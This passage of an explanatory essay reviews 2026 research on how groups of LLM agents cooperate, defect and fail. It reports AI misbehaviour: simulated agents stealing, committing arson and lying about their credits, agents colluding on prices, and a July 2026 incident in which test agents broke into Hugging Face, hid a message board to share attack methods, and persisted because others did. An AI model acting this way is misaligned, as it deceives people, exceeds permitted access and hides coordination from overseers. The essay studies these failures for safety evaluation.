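Several news reports in 2026 described simulated towns in which agents on one model lived peacefully while agents on another committed crimes. The primary source is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Emergence AI. The researchers created five towns with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The agents had jobs such as scientist or conflict mediator, more than 120 tools, lasting memories and a town hall where they could vote on new rules. The instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools made the first three possible. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

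The crime counts for the single-model towns come from Euronews (2026), and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Over 680 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The totals can mislead because the Grok agents were all dead within four days. They committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, at least as many as the Gemini agents, who committed about 4.5. Deception was also about as frequent in the Grok town as in the Claude town, where agents typically lied about having no credits left when they begged for more. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but failed to keep themselves alive, so a low crime count alone doesn't show that a group works well.

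Copies of the same model also didn't always agree. The Gemini agents, all copies of one model, voted in favour of proposals between 55% and 85% of the time. The Claude agents, also copies of one model, cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping.

The design can show that groups with the same rules and starting conditions may end up very differently when their models differ, but it can't support a ranking of models or precise crime rates. As in the AI Village, the agents influence one another, so each town is closer to one observation than to ten. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had the same broad outcomes, but they report figures for only one run of each town. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and they explicitly decline to rank the models.

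The mixed town attracted attention because of a claim that well-behaved agents had picked up bad habits there. Malwarebytes quotes Emergence as saying that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft." By the paper's count, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The count doesn't cover intimidation, so that part of the claim could still be true, but three violations in a single run are very weak evidence of a general effect.

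Violations by Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction, falling from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The mixed-town figure is based on just three agents, and agents on the same model could differ a lot. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes and the third committed three.

### When similarity helps

The habit that led 18 agents to choose the same branch name is useful when agents need to make matching choices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

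| Task | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies were more than twice as good as people at matching. When the goal was to differ, they matched less often, but still gave the same answer in more than a quarter of cases. Their written reasoning often identified the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but two copies may choose the same obscure answer. Two copies that always choose the most probable continuation will always give the same answer to the same prompt. If each instead picked one of the 26 letters at random, they would agree only 4% of the time. A company could avoid such clashes more simply by giving each agent a number to include in its branch names.

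Knowing that a partner is similar may also be a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability s. It expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because the agent's choice is evidence of what its partner will do, but causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't affect the partner, and defecting has a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

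Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest model almost always defected in a single game. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had happened by the time the score reached 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and then less as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

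The agents reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about both players' welfare, so this cooperation doesn't show that models favour their own kind. Cooperation was also much weaker in a game with more than two players. One reason may be that an agent then has to rely on everyone else. If each of nine partners independently has a 90% chance of making the same choice as the agent, the chance that all nine do is 39%.

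A more serious weakness is that the models largely ignored where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it even when the prompt said it came from comparing random coin tosses. A dishonest agent could exploit this by presenting a false score. Models also tended to overrate their similarity when they judged it from a partner's answers and reasoning. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares other ways to support cooperation, such as contracts in which agents agree to pay one another depending on what they do. Contracts, which don't require the agents to resemble one another, raised the average result from 0.07 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

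Both works also warn that agents who cooperate well may collude, as Anthropic's sellers did.

### How much will real agents vary?

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude models. The other studies support this. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors had a correlation of 0.59 between two different models and 0.91 between two copies of the same model. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.60 between copies, which fell to 0.44 when they gave the copies roles such as sceptic. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups with varied personas gave less similar answers and succeeded more often than groups with a single persona.

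But even at a correlation of 0.40, no number of agents is worth more than 2.5 independent ones. Different histories also help only if they affect the decision. Agents within one company probably vary less than agents across the economy, since they may share a system prompt, a harness and a set of records as well as a model.

Lower correlation between agents doesn't always make a team more accurate. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.21 by making the agents' answers much more random, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams mixing five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each ran on just one of those models, but no mixture did significantly better than a team running on the best single model.

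Mixing models can still be worthwhile when one agent checks another. Suppose a deletion needs two approvals, and each agent wrongly approves 5% of unsafe deletions. The chance that both do so is

p² + cp(1 − p).

If the second agent is a copy and the correlation between the two agents' errors is 0.9, 4.5% of unsafe deletions still get through. With a different model and a correlation of 0.6, 3.1% get through, and with independent errors, 0.25% do. To make the errors more independent, the company could replace the second agent with an ordinary program that tests whether the backup can be restored. The program will also have faults, but it is unlikely to fail on the same cases as the model.

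## Can group behaviour be predicted from its members' traits?

When two agents review a deletion, each decides once whether to approve it. Agents that interact repeatedly also react to each other's earlier actions, and an evaluator who tests them separately may never see those reactions.

Suppose two agents play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In an earlier test with a partner who never defected, each cooperated 95% of the time. That test couldn't reveal that each agent, once its partner defects, defects in every later round. The two agents make 100 choices between them, so the chance that they complete all 50 rounds without a defection is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, the first defection comes in about the tenth round. Each agent ends up cooperating in only about 20% of the rounds, compared with 95% in the test.

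Agents that forgive can recover from a defection. Suppose each agent reacts only to its partner's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after a defection. If both agents cooperate at a steady rate c, then c = pc + q(1 − c), which gives

c = q / (1 − p + q).

The table uses p = 95%, so every agent in it would score 95% with a partner who never defects.

| Chance of cooperating after a defection | Long-run cooperation between two such agents |
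|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% |

With the response rates Affonso recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts that two copies would settle at about 38% in a long game, although the model's overall score was 71.5%. The prediction could be wrong if the model also takes earlier moves into account. But an evaluator who knows p and q can make a prediction and check it, which they couldn't do with only the overall score.

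### Testing properties one at a time

Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes a research programme in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that would study separate properties of agents instead of judging agents by how they play whole games. Some studies would establish how a property affects the outcome when agents interact. For example, Piatti and colleagues found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Other studies would measure how strongly a particular agent shows the property. With both results, a researcher could forecast how a group of such agents would behave.

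The programme lists 27 properties in five clusters, based on a workshop in 2025.

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism, spite, favouring some partners over others, patience for future rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting how others will respond, judging whom to trust, assumptions about strangers |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping promises, protecting private information, making threats, deceiving |
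| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Recognising and following norms, punishing those who break them, proposing institutions |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Pursuing goals, finding changes that leave nobody worse off, resisting exploitation |

Permanent retaliation belongs in the strategic cluster, which covers whether an agent imposes costs on those who exploit it.

Tilli has several objections to relying on games. Simple games may not resemble real situations, and in complex ones it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. Small changes in wording can alter how a model plays, and the famous games probably appear in its training data. A model may also recognise the game as a test. An agent that is bad at pursuing its own interests may cooperate by accident, and its developer may mistake this for safety.

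The last objection is weaker for recent models. In tests described below, nearly all of them defected when a game gave them no reason to cooperate, and they usually explained their choices in terms of self-interest. The other objections also apply to tests of single properties. A model's answer to a question about keeping promises can depend on the wording, and the model can recognise the question as a test. Tilli claims only that an evaluator who studies one property can use many different tasks, some of which may look less like tests.

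The effects of properties also don't simply add up, which is a harder problem. In the opening example, cooperation broke down only because each agent both defected unprovoked 5% of the time and never forgave a defection. If the agents had forgiven at once, they would have cooperated in 95% of rounds. If they had never forgiven but had defected unprovoked only once in 1,000 rounds, they would have had a 90% chance of completing 50 rounds without a defection. Tilli accepts that properties overlap and that an agent may show one in some groups but not in others, so she still sees a use for simulated games in checking forecasts that researchers have already made from the properties.

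### From economic games to scientific teams

The most direct attempt to predict teamwork from games comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They tested 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Copies of each model, usually in two groups of five, played six games:

- **Weakest link:** each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own.
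- **Common pool:** each player can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever remains triples, and the players share it equally.
- **Common pool with penalties:** players can also pay to fine members of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** the players have ten rounds to contribute 100 tokens between them, or they face a 50% chance of losing all their savings.
- **O-ring:** each player pays for up to 10 units from a shared stock. A group's output depends on its members' amounts multiplied together, so one zero ruins it. The name comes from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.
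- **Public goods:** each player divides 10 tokens between itself, a fund for its group and a fund for everyone.

The same models then worked in scientific teams on problems with invented data, such as finding out which patients respond to a treatment. In each of over 17,000 runs, four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The four teams shared one budget for the text they read and wrote. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the researchers converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1.

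The table shows how a report's predicted score changes when a model's result in a game is one standard deviation higher. The analysis controls for the model's results in the other games, its size, whether it is a reasoning model, and its scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
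| Tokens taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Tokens taken when penalties are possible | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution in collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Units taken in O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contribution to the group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a cooperative disposition predicts teamwork and is distinct from general ability. But the table doesn't show that cooperative models generally do better. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more to their group's fund wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

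The O-ring result is the most consistent, since models that took fewer units did better on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of conserving shared resources. But in this game a selfish player takes nothing, because units cost it money and benefit the whole group. Everyone does best when each player takes 6. The players fail if they all take 5, and they succeed but overpay if they all take 10. Taking more is cooperative up to about 6 units and wasteful after that, so a single coefficient can't distinguish cooperation from waste.

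The two largest coefficients, +0.651 and −0.520, are for almost the same behaviour. If a model took one standard deviation more in both versions of the common pool, its predicted quality would rise by only 0.131. Large coefficients with opposite signs often appear when two measures are strongly correlated, and they tend to be unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis without letting the science results influence the estimates of game behaviour, the coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261.

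The margins of error are probably also too small. Each model has the same game scores in all its runs, so the study has only 41 different profiles, however many reports the teams wrote. The formula for predicting reports has no term for other differences between models, so it counts each repeated run of a model as new evidence about how game behaviour relates to teamwork.

Some of the scores may reflect a habit of choosing particular numbers rather than cooperation. Several small models chose values near 10 in weakest link, the common pool and collective risk, where an equal share was only about one token per round. An evaluator would call such a model cooperative after weakest link and greedy after the common pool.

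The study also includes an experiment on causes, in which the prompt told agents to reason about what the other players were thinking. These agents played slightly closer to the best collective outcome. In the scientific teams, the same instruction made reports slightly more complete but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality, so more cooperative play in games did not come with a general improvement in teamwork.

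If the profiles predicted group behaviour well, they would save a lot of time. A round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific run. About 20 rounds are enough for a stable profile, so a developer could screen a model in about the time three scientific runs take.

### Agents that estimate their partners' traits

Agents can also make such predictions themselves while they work. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, each agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and writes down its evidence. Four concern warmth (such as trustworthiness) and four concern competence (such as reliability). The agent then plans its next action with these ratings in its context.

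In a test of this, a small model, Qwen3-8B, played 50-round games against scripted partners. Each partner had fixed probabilities of trying to cooperate and of carrying out its choice successfully. One of the games was the stag hunt, in which both players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The agent's payoff was 65% away from the best possible without ratings and 15% away with them, a 77% reduction in the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap was 42% smaller with ratings.

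The stag hunt is the better test of whether the ratings help, because the agent's best choice depends on what its partner does. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose choices never depend on the agent's, defecting always scores higher, so the agent doesn't need to know its partner's traits. Neither game tests whether agents can recognise retaliation, since none of the scripted partners retaliated.

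The method also improved performance in more realistic tasks with several agents, by 3% to 29% depending on the model and task. Ratings that were similar for every partner brought little benefit, which suggests that the agents used the information in the ratings. This is good evidence that estimates of traits can help agents work together. But an agent can correct its ratings after every round, whereas a company choosing agents has to predict what they will do before they meet.

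### Different individuals behind the same average

A forecast can get a group's average right and still be wrong about its members. Suppose everyone in one group cooperates at random half the time, while in another group half the members always cooperate and the rest never do. Both groups average 50% cooperation. If members play in fixed pairs, the chance that both members of a pair cooperate for ten rounds in a row is about one in a million in the first group and about 25% in the second.

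Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a similar mismatch between language models and people. They had language models repeat a large experiment in which people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tested nine open models and used Meta's Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because it came closest to the human average. In a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, people cooperated 36.8% of the time and the agents 29.1%. Cooperation in both groups fell at first, then levelled off.

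Individual agents and people were much less alike. The standard deviation of people's cooperation rates was 17.0 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the agents. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, some of the results came closer to the human ones, but the agents still didn't respond to their neighbours as people did.

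In a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the standard deviation among the agents rose to 14.8 points, close to the 15.8 points among humans. Every agent ran on the same model, so most of the extra variation probably came from their positions in the network.

### Agents that don't adjust to one another

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents respond to their partners at all. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Players who each contribute an equal share of 20 units keep the other 20, while a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 40(1 − p) units each, so contributing is worthwhile for the group only if p is above 50%.

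The researchers ran 3,950 games with five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lower their payoff. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk.

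If six copies of one model play a game together and all contribute 2 units in every round, they may be following a fixed rule or responding to one another. To find out which, Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the group couldn't reach its target, so the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently.

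Fixed habits should make a group easier to predict, because an evaluator can add up what its members usually contribute, but the group's success can still depend on a very small difference. If six agents each contribute 2 units in all ten rounds, the total is exactly the 120 units the group needs. If one of them contributes nothing in the last round, the total is 118 and the group misses its target. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, each of the other five then expects to keep 2 units instead of 20. An estimate of each agent's average contribution to within 5% would be good by the standards of most trait measurements, but not precise enough to predict whether this group would succeed. In the mixed groups, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often did cause failure, unless the others had contributed more than their share.

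Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying the models that earn more. In a population of six, where all the agents play in one group, the model that contributed least won out, because an agent that contributes less than the others in the same game always earns more than they do. In randomly mixed populations of 30, where agents also compared themselves with members of other groups, some of which had failed, a model that contributed exactly its share won out at moderate and high risk. The trait that spread therefore depended on the population's size as well as on the models.

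### How much the rules decide

Agents with the same traits can behave very differently under different rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four social dilemmas. It then added rules that give selfish players a reason to cooperate, such as the contracts mentioned earlier. The results are on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

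| Added rule | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation | Agents change partners but see what each new partner did before | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation | They also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator choose for them, according to a plan they know in advance | 0.70 |
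| Contracts | Agents can agree to pay one another depending on what they do | 0.80 |

Without an added rule, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. Anyone forecasting from those single games would have judged the other five uncooperative, but most of them did well with contracts or a mediator.

The rules alone don't determine the result either. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can each make cooperation a stable choice for rational players, though the results for repetition and extended reputation assume a high enough chance of further rounds. But universal defection also remains stable, so the theory can't explain why the average was 0.23 with extended reputation and 0.80 with contracts. Part of the explanation must be how these models use each rule. With reputation, for example, they cooperated less with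 partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

The proof relies on the same strategy as the opening example, which is to retaliate permanently after any defection. The threat of retaliation keeps players cooperating if they never defect by accident, but if each player defects unprovoked 5% of the time, retaliation soon ends their cooperation. Matches in the repetition experiment lasted five rounds on average, and two agents like those in the example would have about a 60% chance of completing a match of that length without a defection.

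The models' ranking by payoff also changed with the rules. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average payoff with repetition and with contracts but the lowest with either kind of reputation. The margins of error for reputation are wide, so its exact rank there is uncertain. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated without an added rule, earned the least with a mediator, partly because it often failed to use one. Ranking the models by how often they cooperated in single games would therefore have poorly predicted which of them would benefit from a mediator.

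### Are safeguards on single agents enough?

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15 ways groups can fail. In one simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay to guarantee their place in the queue. Pairs of agents sometimes helped each other to the front and kept delaying the rest. In another, sellers drifted towards high prices even though they had no channel for making agreements. Warning agents not to collude, or telling them to behave fairly, often failed to stop such behaviour while they still gained from it.

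Other groups failed without any agent being selfish. A moderator that began by opposing the majority gradually gave in to it. When one agent appeared to have authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the plan that agent preferred. Groups with fixed roles followed clear instructions and organised themselves when instructions were very vague. They did worst when instructions were partly ambiguous, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles.

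Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these failures on their own. That is convincing where the rules reward bad behaviour, since an instruction to be fair leaves the reward in place. They also claim that nobody can predict such failures from any single agent in isolation, but whether that is true depends on what "isolation" means. An evaluator can test one agent by giving it scripted messages from colleagues who all favour a wrong answer, or from a supposed superior. De Marzo and colleagues predicted when groups would reach agreement from a curve of how a single agent responds to a majority. An evaluator can measure that curve by testing one agent among scripted partners, but not by testing it alone with its task.

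An incident in July 2026 shows why such tests matter. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the agents set up a hidden message board, used it to share attack methods, and in some cases reasoned that they should continue because others were. Anderson argues that current evaluations largely fail to measure how groups behave. Tests of single agents might have revealed a willingness to cheat, but not how that willingness would spread through the group.

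Hammond and colleagues had warned in general terms that groups of agents might collude in dangerous ways, but nobody had turned that warning into a forecast for these particular agents. The case is also limited evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson adds that the agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

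### What a valid forecast needs

A company can test whether traits predict how its agents will behave together by measuring the traits, writing down a forecast for each group, and only then letting the groups interact. If it chooses the traits after seeing which groups failed, it can almost always find a trait that seems to explain the failures.

Suppose three billing agents must all approve a deletion, and each sees the earlier answers before giving its own. In tests, each agent wrongly approves 5% of unsafe deletions when alone and 50% when a scripted colleague has already approved. If the third agent reacts to two approvals as it does to one, the forecast is that the group will wrongly approve 1.25% of unsafe deletions (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5).

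The company needs something to compare this with. A baseline should use only what it would know without studying traits, namely how capable the agents are and what the rules require. Here, three independent agents with a 5% error rate would all approve 0.0125% of unsafe deletions, a hundredth of the other forecast. One way to compare the two is

improvement = 1 − (error of the trait forecast / error of the baseline).

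If the groups turn out to approve 1% of unsafe deletions, the errors are 0.25 and 0.9875 percentage points, and the improvement is about 0.75. An improvement of 0 would mean the company had gained nothing by measuring the traits. Even a large improvement wouldn't prove that the agents were deferring to one another, because agents that find the same cases difficult also tend to err together. To separate the two explanations, the company could show an agent the same deletions with and without its colleague's approval.

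The forecast also has to work for groups that weren't used to develop it. With ten models, the company can form 120 different groups of three. If it sets two models aside, it can use the 56 groups without them to work out how traits relate to results, then forecast results for the other 64. Testing only new combinations of the same eight models would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether the method works for a new model.

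Kumar and colleagues come closest to this standard, because they measured behaviour in games separately from teamwork and took capability into account. Their full formula accounts for about 30% of the variance in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. These figures include the effects of the task and of the models' general abilities, and they don't report how much lower the figures would be without the game results. They also fitted the formula to all 41 models, and each scientific team ran on a single model. A developer could repeat the study with a few models held back from the fitting and with teams that mix models.

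The company could use the result to decide when to test whole groups. If forecasts are accurate for new combinations of familiar models but fail when a group includes a new model, the company can regroup its existing agents using their individual scores, but it still has to test any group that includes a new or updated model.
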